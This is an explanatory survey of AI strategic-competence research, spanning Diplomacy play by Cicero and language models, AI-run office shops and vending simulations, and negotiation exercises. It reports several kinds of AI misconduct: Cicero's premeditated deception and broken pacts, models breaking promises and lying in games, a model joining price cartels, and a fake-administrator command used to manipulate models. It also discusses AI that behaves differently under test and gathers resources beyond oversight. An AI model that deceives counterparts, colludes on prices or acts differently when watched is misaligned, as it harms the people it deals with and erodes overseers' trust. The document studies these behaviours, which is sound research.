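# What AI negotiation, business-management and Diplomacy trials reveal about emerging strategic competence

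## The trials and the question they are asked to answer

Strategic competence is skill at reaching a goal over many steps when other parties with their own goals respond to what one does. Diplomats and shopkeepers both need it. Since 2022 researchers have tested AI systems for it in the board game Diplomacy, bargaining exercises, simulated businesses and real shops, and the results are hard to reconcile. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. When employees began ordering cubes of tungsten, a dense and costly metal, the model bought a stock of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). In 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety company, had a later model, Claude Opus 5, run a simulated vending machine alongside rival AI sellers. Opus 5 proposed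 or joined a price cartel, an agreement among sellers to keep prices up, in all six of its games, according to the company's post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The next model in the series, Opus 5.5, never took part in a cartel.

Selling below cost is a beginner's mistake, while organising a cartel, whatever one thinks of the ethics, takes some grasp of what rivals want and how they will react. But the two episodes are weak evidence of progress, because the model, the setting and the kind of counterpart all changed between them. The shopkeeper model dealt with real people who enjoyed provoking it, and the cartel model dealt with programs in a simulation. A fair comparison has to start from what each trial tests.

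### Agents and the situations they face

All the systems in these trials contain a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer text. On its own, a language model answers a message and stops. An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools such as email, search and payments to pursue a task. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent chose what to stock and what to charge. It could search the web for products, email a wholesaler, talk to customers on the office messaging system, keep notes and change the prices at the checkout.

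A scaffold is the set of instructions, tools, memory and procedures that engineers build around a model to make it work as an agent. Because a good scaffold may make up for a weak model, it is easy to misjudge how much each contributed to a result. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *PieArena*, a large set of negotiation trials, by running their models both off the shelf and with a scaffold of two modules. One tracks what the opposing side seems to want, and the second sets goals and tactics for each round. Elicitation is the broader work of bringing out what a model can do, through prompts, tools and effort settings. A poor result may therefore mean that the model lacks a skill, or only that nobody has yet found the set-up that brings it out.

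A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Long trials overflow it. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, a full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and a model produces 60 to 100 million tokens on average. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper note-taking tools because the shop's whole history would not have fit in the window. Some scaffolds also summarize the agent's past record when the window fills, which engineers call compaction. The agent then loses any details the summary omits, unless it has saved them elsewhere.

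Nearly everything in these trials happens in a mixed-motive setting, where the parties' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. A shop and its wholesaler both gain from trading, but every dollar off the price is a gain for the shop and a loss for the wholesaler. Chess has no such overlap, because whatever helps White hurts Black. In Diplomacy, the overlap exists from the start, because players need allies to grow but must eventually overtake them. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, chose the game to test language models partly because success requires balancing cooperation and competition.

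### Five skills

Strategic competence divides into five skills: predicting others, bargaining, staying coherent over long periods, resisting manipulation, and making or breaking agreements. A system can do well at one and badly at another, so a single score for "strategy" tends to mislead.

Predicting others means forming a correct idea of what another party wants and will do next. Diplomacy is a severe test of this. Seven players, each in charge of a European power on the eve of the First World War, write their orders in secret and reveal them together, so nobody can wait and react. In full-press Diplomacy they may also send each other private messages, and no rule binds them to what they write, so each player has to work out which messages to believe. PieArena tests the same skill on a smaller scale, as neither negotiator sees how the other values the terms on offer or what the other would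 fall back on if the talks failed.

Bargaining is the ability to reach a deal that is better than no deal and to secure a good part of its value. Each party has a reservation price, the worst price it would accept. If a seller would go down to $80 and a buyer would go up to $100, the $20 gap is the surplus, and any price in between divides it. When there are several terms to settle, the parties can also enlarge the surplus. If a job candidate cares mostly about the city and a recruiter cares mostly about the starting date, each can give way on the other's point, and both end up better off than if they had split every difference. Zhu and colleagues adapted both kinds of exercise from courses at a business school. One covers only the price of a property, and another covers the terms of a job offer. The two sides exchange free-form messages for up to six rounds, and a fixed formula then converts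 the contract into a payoff for each. In the vending simulations, bargaining is only one of many tasks, since the agent also has to sell what it has bought.

Long-horizon coherence is the ability to keep facts, plans and goals consistent over thousands of actions. It can be difficult even without a clever opponent. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the original vending-machine simulation to test it. Balancing stock, placing orders, setting prices and covering a daily fee are each simple jobs, but doing them all over a run of more than 20 million tokens is hard. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise describes the second version of the simulation as a measure of reliability over long stretches, as opposed to reasoning in a single shot. Strategy depends on this coherence, since a negotiator who forgets in June what she agreed in May cannot carry out a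 plan. The real shops require the same coherence from an agent for weeks at a time.

Resisting manipulation means holding to one's goal when another party lies, flatters or claims an authority it does not have. Andon Labs built a test of this into Vending-Bench 2, where some simulated suppliers quote unreasonable prices or attempt a bait-and-switch, and the agent must notice and go elsewhere. The office shops test the skill in a less planned way, because customers can write whatever they like to the shopkeeper. Anthropic's employees tried to make theirs misbehave as soon as they had the chance. Duffy and colleagues staged a controlled version in Diplomacy, using a position in which every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a prescribed method, such as reasoned argument, sincere apology, plain lying or a command from a fake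 administrator.

Making or breaking agreements covers choosing partners, deciding what to promise them, and judging when a promise is still worth keeping. It is the most awkward of the five, because a betrayal that wins the game counts as skill. The trials differ widely in how far they test it. In PieArena, the payoffs follow once both sides accept a deal, and neither can go back on it, whereas promises in Diplomacy are not binding. Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version in which Opus 5 joined its cartels, is closer to Diplomacy. Several agents run machines at the same location and may trade or collaborate, but Andon Labs scores each of them alone. An agent can therefore profit from an agreement on prices, and may profit more if it undercuts the others while they keep to it.

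### The trials

The oldest of these systems is Cicero, which the technology company Meta built for full-press Diplomacy in 2022 by combining a language model with planning algorithms. Unlike most later entrants, it was a specialist system trained on records of human play. The shops came later and have multiplied. In December 2025 Anthropic published an account of the second phase of its own experiment, and the news site The Decoder reported that this phase used newer models and added locations in New York and London. Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the first shop, had by then expanded to other sites. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses.

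| Trial | Year | System | Setting | Counterparts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 2022 | Meta's specialised Diplomacy system | Full-press Diplomacy | People |
| Diplomacy games of Duffy and colleagues | 2025 | General-purpose language models | Full-press Diplomacy | Programs |
| Vending-Bench | 2025 | Several language models, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini | Simulated vending machine | Programs |
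| Vending-Bench 2 | 2025–26 | Successive models from many companies | Simulated vending machine over one year, with some dishonest suppliers | Programs |
| Vending-Bench Arena | 2025–26 | Several agents in each game | Rival simulated machines at one location | Programs, including the rival agents |
| Project Vend, first phase | 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office | People |
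| Project Vend, second phase | 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | Real shops, with New York and London added | People |
| Andon Labs' office machines | 2025 | Agents based on language models | Seven real vending machines | People |
| PieArena | 2026 | 13 language models | Negotiation exercises from business-school courses | Programs; for GPT-5 also business students |

The counterparts, listed in the last column, affect what a trial can show. When they are programs, researchers can repeat a trial many times under similar conditions. Duffy and colleagues, for example, always gave the model under test the same country, France, and the same six opponents, all copies of one small model. But a good score may then owe something to weak opposition. People are less predictable and can tell each other what they have learned, but a researcher cannot rerun the same weeks in an office shop with a different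 model. Some trials also mix real and simulated elements. In the first phase of Project Vend, the customers were real, but Andon Labs played the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge, and the agent's email tool could not send real emails.

### Two claims

People who find such trials reassuring tend to hope that strategic skill in AI will rise gradually and visibly. These are two separate claims. The first is that skill grows in steps small enough for each generation of models to resemble the one before it. This is a claim about the systems, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone tests them. The second is that people can see the rise before it becomes dangerous. This depends as much on what people test, which records they read and what they are prepared to take seriously as it does on the systems.

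Either claim can hold without the other. Skill might creep upwards for years in some line of work where nobody measures it, or it might leap from one model to the next on a public leaderboard, with everyone watching. (Whether to expect a leap at all is an old argument in the field, with serious people on both sides.)

Whether AI systems gain skill gradually, and whether people can see it happening, matters in disputes over AI risk because warning time depends on both. Warning time is the interval between when people can recognise that a dangerous level of skill is approaching and when some system reaches it. During that time developers can strengthen safeguards, legislators can act, and firms can decide what not to hand over to an agent. An abrupt rise leaves little warning time however closely people watch, and a slow but hidden one may leave just as little, because the interval begins only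 when somebody is able to notice. Strategic skill deserves particular attention because of its uses. Petersson points out that many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require a system to acquire capital, which the vending simulations reward. Anthropic expects that criminals could use money-making agents to finance themselves in the near term, and that more autonomous systems may later have their own reasons to gather resources without human oversight. Someone who expects the rise to be both gradual and visible can reasonably favour watching closely and responding as the evidence comes in, while someone who doubts either has grounds for wanting safeguards earlier.

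Testing the claim of gradual rise requires scores from successive models on the same trial. Andon Labs changed the suppliers, the planning tools and the scoring between the first Vending-Bench and the second, so results from the two versions are not directly comparable. A better scaffold can also raise a score with no change in the model. A total that rises smoothly could hide an abrupt change in one of the five skills, for instance if a model suddenly became able to organise its rivals while its stock-keeping improved at the usual pace.

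How visible a skill is depends greatly on who is looking. Andon Labs counts an agent's false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the agent's context window at the time, or if the agent's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The company can apply this rule because it has the complete record of each run, whereas a real supplier would have had only the email. A skill can therefore be obvious to the people who run a trial but invisible to the people on whom an agent later uses it. Even the complete record may mislead if the model shows simulation awareness, meaning that it states or seems to believe that it is in a test, because it might then behave differently than it would in an actual business.

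## Planning and negotiating in the game of Diplomacy

The rules of Diplomacy make it hard for a player to get far alone. The board is a map of Europe with 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Each of the seven players starts with three or four centres and may keep one army or fleet for every centre held. Each turn, a player can order each unit to stay put, move to a neighbouring region, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so a lone attacker cannot dislodge a defender. If Germany's army in Munich attacks a French army in Burgundy alone, the attack fails, but if an Italian army in Marseilles supports it, two units outweigh one and the French army has to leave.

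Before the spring and autumn moves of each game year, players exchange private messages, mostly about who will support whom. Italy may promise Germany its support and France its loyalty, and neither will know whether Italy meant it until the orders are revealed. A player who takes 18 centres wins outright. This is uncommon, so tournaments usually stop games at a fixed date and divide the score. In the games that Meta used to test Cicero, play stopped at the end of 1908, and each player's share was proportional to the square of the number of centres held, so twelve centres earned four times as much as six.

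### How Cicero planned its moves

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, published in *Science* in December 2022 by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues at Meta, introduced the program Cicero. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that trains against copies of itself will in principle learn a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That guarantee disappears when players need allies, because the copies may settle on habits that human partners can't understand. The team had seen this with an earlier program, which was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people.

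The team therefore tied Cicero's planning to records of human play. It obtained 125,261 games from webDiplomacy.net. Of these, 40,408 included conversation, with almost 13 million messages in all. Using models trained on these games, Cicero repeatedly predicted what each player would do, planned its own orders, decided what to propose to a particular player, wrote a message, and checked the message before sending it. It recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and submitted the latest version at the end of the turn.

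The predictions start from a language model that imitates people. It takes in the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations, and gives a probability to each combination of orders that a player might submit. Such a set of probabilities is a policy, and the team calls this one the anchor policy. Imitation alone proved brittle, since a model can pick up accidental links between what people write and what they do. Cicero corrected the anchor with a planning algorithm, piKL, which treats every player as someone who mostly does what people do but also looks after their own interests. For each player i, it seeks the policy that maximises

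Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ · KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

- πᵢ is the policy of player i, and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other players.
- uᵢ is the expected value of that policy for player i, given how the others play. It estimates the share of the final score that the player will end up with.
- τᵢ is the anchor policy, the human-like prediction for player i.
- KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy departs from the anchor. It is the average of log(πᵢ(a)/τᵢ(a)) over actions a drawn from πᵢ, and it is zero when the two policies are identical.
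- λ is the anchor strength, a number that fixes how much expected value a player must gain to justify a given departure from human habit.
- Uᵢ is the result, value minus the penalty for unusual play.

If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy for player i has a simple form:

πᵢ(a) ∝ τᵢ(a) · exp(Qᵢ(a)/λ)

Here Qᵢ(a) is the expected value of action a, and ∝ means "proportional to". The formula raises or lowers the human probability of each action according to its expected value. Suppose that people in a certain position hold their ground 75% of the time and attack 25% of the time, and that attacking is worth an extra 0.03, or three percentage points of the total score. With λ at 0.3, the predicted chance of an attack rises only to 27%. With λ at 0.03 it rises to about 48%, and with λ at 0.003 an attack is almost certain.

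Since every player's best policy depends on everyone else's, piKL works in rounds, each time computing new responses to the earlier ones and averaging the results. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Brown, Dinan and colleagues, reports that Cicero considered 35 likely actions for each player and ran 256 rounds. In each round it drew λ from six values, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.3 before some adjustments, so that its predictions allowed for opponents who follow habit as well as those who calculate their best move.

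Messages in Diplomacy are private, so if Cicero, playing Italy, tells Austria that it will move to Venice, its calculation should not have France respond as though France had read the message. Cicero therefore ran piKL separately with each of the six other players and combined the six predictions. It then chose the orders with the highest value of uᵢ(aᵢ, π₋ᵢ) + λ log τᵢ(aᵢ), its expected score plus a small bonus for orders a person would be likely to give after the same conversations. Here λ was only 0.003, so Cicero was much freer to depart from human habits than it assumed most other players were.

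The values came from a network that received no messages as input. The team trained it through self-play, with a penalty for deviating from human play.

### From a plan to a message

The team used "intent" to mean a pair of planned actions, one for Cicero and one for the player it was writing to. Cicero's action was the one it planned to take that turn. For the recipient's action, Cicero considered only those the recipient was reasonably likely to take and picked the one that would help Cicero most. The dialogue model then wrote a message consistent with both actions. If the intent had Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's help, the message might be a request to support that move.

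A language model learns to follow intents only if its training examples include them, and the human messages had none. The team therefore labelled each message with another model's prediction of what the two players would do if the conversation ended there. The orders players later submitted would have been poor labels because people lie and change their minds. The team trained the labelling model on a subset of the data that excluded the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. It identified those turns by estimating how likely a complaint about lying would be at the start of the next turn.

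Two expert players, both members of the team, rated messages in 126 game situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. When the model saw only the conversation, its messages matched Cicero's plan in 76% of cases, and the experts rated 21% of them as high quality. When it also saw the board and the intents, the figures rose to 93% and 37%, which means that most of Cicero's raw messages were no better than an average human player's.

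Filters removed some of Cicero's flawed messages before it sent them. The team corrupted human messages, for example by swapping one place name for another, and trained 16 classifiers to tell the corrupted messages from the real ones. Together the classifiers rejected 53% of drafts in the tournament games. Another filter removed messages that made Cicero's planned orders look less likely, which usually meant that the text didn't match the plan. A third estimated how each draft would change the recipient's behaviour. When the wording mattered enough, Cicero discarded the three worst of eight drafts, which kept it from telling an enemy where it was about to attack.

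### One turn between France and England

Bakhtin and colleagues use one position to show how talk and planning interact. Cicero, playing France, is fighting England, although both would gain by stopping. It has just offered a truce that would free England to deal with Russia and France to deal with Italy. The team shows what Cicero does after each of three possible replies.

Suppose Cicero is playing France, and England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet goes back to the North Atlantic. The anchor policy now reflects this agreement, and Cicero puts the chance that the English fleet will withdraw to the North Sea at 85%. Cicero pulls back its own fleet as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast. If England instead replies that France has been fighting it all game and that it cannot trust the offer, Cicero puts the chance of an attack at about 90%. Cicero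 then sends its fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast to defend.

In the remaining reply, England sets a trap by agreeing to leave the Channel only if France, played by Cicero, moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. An agent relying on imitation alone might accept this friendly bargain, but Cicero's planning leads it to refuse because moving the armies would leave it too exposed. Cicero withdraws the fleet and keeps the armies where they are.

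Cicero's caution about messages comes from the two terms of the piKL formula. The first reflects what people usually do after a similar conversation, and the second reflects what the other player would gain by doing something else. In a small way, this combines prediction with resistance to manipulation, although no component of Cicero labels a message as true or false.

### Forty anonymous games

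Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net, facing 82 different people and sending 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. Each negotiation period lasted five minutes, so a whole game fitted into two hours. Cicero's mean score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' average of 12.4%. An equal split among seven players would give each 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

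Cicero's opponents did not know they were playing a program. The website told users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but nobody warned the players in a particular game. Brown and colleagues gave no warning because, in earlier experiments without dialogue, some people had tried to pick out the program to attack it. Cicero therefore earned its 25.8% while passing for a person, and it might have earned less if its rivals had been able to gang up on it.

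The short turns probably also helped Cicero. It sometimes sent messages that contradicted its own plans or the state of the board, and the team suspects that players overlooked these because they were in a hurry and because people make similar mistakes. One player voiced a suspicion in a chat after a game, but it went no further. The experiment shows that Cicero can play well at a fast pace, but not whether it could keep up a negotiation over days, as some online games require.

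### Tactics or talk?

A good score in Diplomacy can come from skilful negotiation or skilful orders, and Meta's league results don't separate the two. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate them in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They first ran 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, with only three copies able to send messages in each game. In some games the three wrote ordinary English. In others only their messages about game actions were delivered, and in the rest random messages from old games replaced Cicero's own. The best of these conditions added 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with an uncertainty range of −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 centres.

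Copies of one program plan by the same method, though, so they may predict each other well enough without talking that conversation adds little. Games with people are the better test. Wongkamjan and colleagues organised 24 of them, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Turns lasted ten minutes, and this time the players knew in advance that a program was in the game.

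Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games by chance. A country-by-country comparison is more informative. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres as Austria and 6.9 as Turkey, while people averaged 1.0 and 1.1. The two were almost level as Italy, at 4.1 and 3.9. Cicero had the higher average with all seven countries, though the samples are small (people played England only five times).

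To measure persuasion, the researchers asked each human player to enter their intended orders before any talk began, and used Cicero's initial plan as the equivalent. A suggestion counted as persuasive if the recipient had not planned to follow it and then did. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of their attempts. Cicero persuaded people in only 10.9% of its attempts, although it tried about as often per message. People persuaded Cicero in 8.6% of their attempts, which may reflect resistance to manipulation, poor cooperation, or both.

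Cicero may have been less persuasive partly because of its reputation. By the end of a game, players could identify the program fairly reliably, and they treated it differently. They marked about 5% of their own messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, compared with about 2% of their messages to other people. They also suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of one another's. Anyone would find it harder to persuade people who distrusted them. Even so, Cicero held far more territory than the people it failed to persuade, which is hard to explain unless its success came mostly from tactics.

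Cicero related dialogue only to the orders for the current turn, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it had no model of how a message might affect its relationships with other players over the rest of the game. Programs had reached expert level in the version of Diplomacy without messages before Cicero appeared, so strong tactical methods already existed.

Among human players, talk and success go together. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, had a language model label eight tactics in the messages of about 4,000 human games. All eight correlated with gains in supply centres during the same year, with coefficients from 0.13 to 0.24. Discussing concrete moves had the strongest link, followed by building rapport. These correlations are weak, and a player who is doing well may simply have more to write about. But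 eventual winners used the tactics more than losers did even when they held the same number of centres, so a strong position is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Good human players may owe part of their success to conversation, whereas Cicero reached a similar level by bargaining adequately and calculating better.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues say they made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", in a game where dishonesty is common. Their evidence is mainly Cicero's design. It based its messages on the orders it actually planned to give (its "intents"), and the team had removed the most suspicious turns from the data used for the intents. One developer went further, saying Cicero would never intentionally backstab.

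Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the game transcripts for *AI Deception*, a survey of deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and rejected both statements. In one game Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and reported back to Germany that it was ready. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception, because Cicero made the plan against England before promising to defend it. In other cases Cicero made an agreement and later broke it. Playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression pact, and when the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.

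Park and colleagues also report that after Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. They count this as a bald-faced lie that may have won trust, but it looks more like imitation than strategy. Brown and colleagues had noticed that the dialogue model invented details of a personal life, since people chat about such things during games. They blocked about a hundred words and phrases to prevent this, but the girlfriend message evidently got through.

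Much of the dispute is about what counts as honesty. Meta's engineers tried to make each message agree with Cicero's plan at the moment of writing, but the plan could change afterwards. The only thing that held Cicero to its word was a small bonus for acting as a person would after the same conversation. Suppose the anchor policy gives a probability of 80% to keeping an agreement and 1% to a particular betrayal. With λ at 0.003, the bonus for keeping the agreement is about 0.013, so Cicero would break it for any gain above 1.3 percentage points of the total score. A system like this can write sincere promises all game and still be an unreliable ally. The filter that stopped it from revealing attacks also let it conceal them without writing anything false.

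Park and colleagues define deception by its effects, as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth. By that standard, a promise is deceptive if the speaker will drop it as soon as doing so becomes advantageous, even if it was accurate when written. The North Sea case is more damaging because the promise there seems to have been false from the start. The cause may be a failure in the link between plan and text, which the team knew was imperfect. On a small test set, the filter for such mismatches caught only 65% of them.

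Examples picked from transcripts cannot show how often Cicero broke its commitments. Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector that compares the moves promised in a message with the orders that follow. It flagged 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people as broken commitments, and 1.5% of people's messages to one another. The detector is crude, since only about half of the messages it flagged were real cases and it could not detect breaches of a general promise of alliance. With that caution, the results support the claim that Cicero was "largely honest" compared with human Diplomacy players, but the transcripts contradict the claim that it never intentionally backstabbed.

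*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan et al., 2025) uses value estimates from Cicero's planner to flag proposals from other players that are likely to be deceptive.

### Language models without a planner

The models that Duffy and colleagues tested in 2025 had neither Cicero's training on Diplomacy records nor its planner. Their scaffold describes the board in text and lists each unit's nearest enemies, reachable supply centres and legal moves. Each model keeps a private diary and rates every other power on a scale from enemy to ally. After three rounds of messages, it submits its orders. If it takes more than 30 seconds or writes an invalid order, the scaffold tries again and, if that fails, orders the unit to hold.

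Each model played 20 games as France, none of which ran past 1925. Devstral-Small, a small model with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size), played all six opponents. The score is the number of years survived plus the number of supply centres held, with a bonus for an early win. Judging by the size of the published scores, years are counted from 1900, so a France that lasts until 1925 and holds ten centres scores 35.

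| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

The margins of error for the top six models overlap, so their order means little. The gap between the top and bottom models is real and broadly follows their general ability. Duffy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between Diplomacy scores and ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. They also conclude that skill clearly increases with model size, but the table supports this only loosely, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters outscored a Qwen model with 235 billion.

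The researchers repeated the games for OpenAI's o3 and Kimi-K2 without any messages. o3 then beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, whereas with messages the difference was 0.65 and could easily have been chance. Other powers had rated o3 warmly even when it was large, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that friendships may have made it reluctant to take its allies' territory, which would have reduced its lead. One comparison between two models is weak evidence for this explanation, but the result does show again that success in talk doesn't always bring success on the map.

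#### What prompting changed

The models made elementary mistakes. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders, depending on the model. An attack on an equal defender fails without support, yet the models seldom ordered one unit to support another, and they often got the order wrong when they did. They also left units in place far too often. The models tended to copy past orders, so in tests on single positions they performed better when the researchers removed the record of those orders.

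The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Mistral Small ordered 58.9% of its units to hold before the prompt was changed, and 45.8% when it mildly encouraged attack. After two more rounds of rewriting, the figure fell to 24.1%. The final prompt described holding as certain defeat and told the model that its units were conquistadors. Playing France, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games with this prompt and three out of ten without it, and captured nearly twice as many supply centres with it.

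Ten games a side is a small sample, but the effect is large enough to affect how one reads the ranking. Duffy and colleagues used plain prompts for the ranking to avoid steering the models' behaviour, so its scores describe what the models did with little elicitation. A few prompt rewrites were enough to show that the small models' weak results did not mark the limit of their ability. The improvement was tactical, in that the prompt taught the models to attack, which almost any human beginner learns after a game or two.

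#### Persuasion and promises

In the staged position where every power regarded Turkey as an enemy, appeals to reason, fairness and empathy achieved very little. Lies and sincere apologies did better. The fake administrator's command was the most powerful method, shifting the other players' attitudes more than twice as far as the best honest or dishonest argument. Duffy and colleagues report success rates of 31% for the command and 11% for lying. All the targets were copies of Mistral Small with no instructions on how to treat such commands, which a human player would presumably not have taken seriously, so the results are better evidence of one small model's gullibility than of the persuaders' eloquence.

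The researchers also used two instances of GPT-4o to track promises in eight games for each of four models. One identified the promises, and the other judged whether the next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with Mistral Small and Qwen3 in between. These rates aren't directly comparable to Cicero's 0.76%, which Wongkamjan and colleagues calculated as a share of all messages, most of which promised nothing.

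Models can also break promises by mistake. They broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models consider how much a promise would limit them strategically, since neutrality is easy to honour and support ties up a unit. Errors could also explain the difference, because these models get support orders wrong more often than any other kind, and the judge counted a failure to act as a breach. A model that promised support and then wrote an invalid order would be indistinguishable from one that broke its promise deliberately. Until someone separates the two, the rates measure unreliability, whatever its cause.

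### Public matches and later studies

Many people first heard of this work through public matches. According to Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy and his collaborators launched a version on 5 June 2025 in which a different model commanded each of the seven powers, and they streamed the games on Twitch. Writing for the technology outlet Every, Duffy described o3 as scheming against and manipulating the other models, and Anthropic's Claude as stubbornly preferring peace to victory. According to the stronger account in the Product Hunt launch note, o3 lied and backstabbed its way to victory, while Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* later reported that ChatGPT had won "a battle for world domination".

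These accounts are impressions of memorable games by people who were promoting the project. The promise-tracking study covered neither o3 nor Claude. One measurement fits the story about Claude. In Duffy and colleagues' data, models generally came to rate the other powers as enemies as their own territory grew, and Claude 4 Opus was the exception. A refusal to betray is not necessarily a lack of skill, since a model may see the opportunity and decline it, but scores don't distinguish between the two.

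Later studies have tested parts of the game instead of full play. Li and colleagues had each of three small models reply to a partner's last message at 1,000 moments from human games. The models' replies contained less reassurance and fewer personal thoughts than people's messages do. Training on 18,420 messages from human players whose position was improving brought the models' style closer to the human one. The researchers did not test whether this change helps win games, and there is little reason to assume it does, since Cicero's victories seem to have owed little to its messages.

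*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) reports a more basic weakness. It tests whether language models can predict the next board from a set of orders. The study took 504 real turns, changed one player's orders at a time, and compared the predicted effect with the true one. The models saw either that player's orders alone or everybody's. Seeing everybody's orders should help a great deal, because the outcome of a move in Diplomacy depends on what the neighbours do. It did help models specially trained for the task, but models that worked from a prompt alone showed no comparable gain. Cicero did not face this difficulty, because a conventional game engine worked out the consequences of orders for it.

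None of these studies of general-purpose models includes a game against people or against Cicero. Duffy and colleagues leave human opponents for future work, and Li and colleagues and the 2026 study played no full games. The closest to a direct comparison is *Richelieu* (2024), which tests an agent built on a language model against earlier Diplomacy systems and describes Meta's 2022 negotiating model as one of them. But Richelieu improves by playing against itself, so it is not a general-purpose model without training in the game either. o3's 41.2 points and Cicero's 25.8% are therefore not on a common scale. The 2022 specialist appears to be ahead of the 2025 generalists, but the evidence for this is indirect, such as the rate of invalid orders. The ranked models date from the middle of 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how a 2026 model would play.

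## Bargaining over prices and packages

In a bargaining exercise, everything a negotiator wins comes from its offers and arguments, whereas a Diplomacy player can also move armies. Researchers write the preferences, so they can calculate how much a deal is worth to each side.

### Dividing a surplus and enlarging it

Suppose the owner of a used bicycle will accept no less than $40 and a buyer will pay no more than $100. These are their reservation prices, and the $60 between them is the surplus. If they settle on $55, the seller gains $15 and the buyer $45, so the seller takes 25% of the surplus and the buyer 75%. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, define these surplus shares as

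seller's share = (p − s) / (b − s)

buyer's share = (b − p) / (b − s)

- s is the seller's reservation price.
- b is the buyer's reservation price.
- p is the price they agree on.

If b is lower than s, there is no surplus and the only rational outcome is no deal. Neither side knows the other's limit, so they have to negotiate to find out whether a deal is possible.

Surplus shares cover only completed deals, so they mean little without the deal rate, the proportion of negotiations that end in agreement. A tougher seller who takes 60% of the surplus but closes only 40% of possible deals gets about 24% of the available surplus, slightly less than the bicycle owner who takes 25% every time.

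When a buyer and seller negotiate a second issue as well as price, the total gain they can share is no longer fixed. If the buyer would pay up to $20 extra for next-day delivery and it would cost the seller $5, including it in the deal adds $15 to that total.

| Deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55, no delivery | $15 | $45 | $60 |
| $65, with delivery | $20 | $55 | $75 |
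| $75, with delivery | $30 | $45 | $75 |

In the second deal, the seller concedes on delivery and the buyer concedes on price, and both do better than in the first deal. Raising the price from $65 to $75 only moves $10 from the buyer to the seller. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point generally: the price cancels out when the two sides' gains are added together, so only the other terms can increase the total. Increasing the total is called creating value, and taking a larger share of it is called claiming value. These aims conflict, because a buyer who reveals how much she wants delivery gives the seller a reason to charge her $20 for it.

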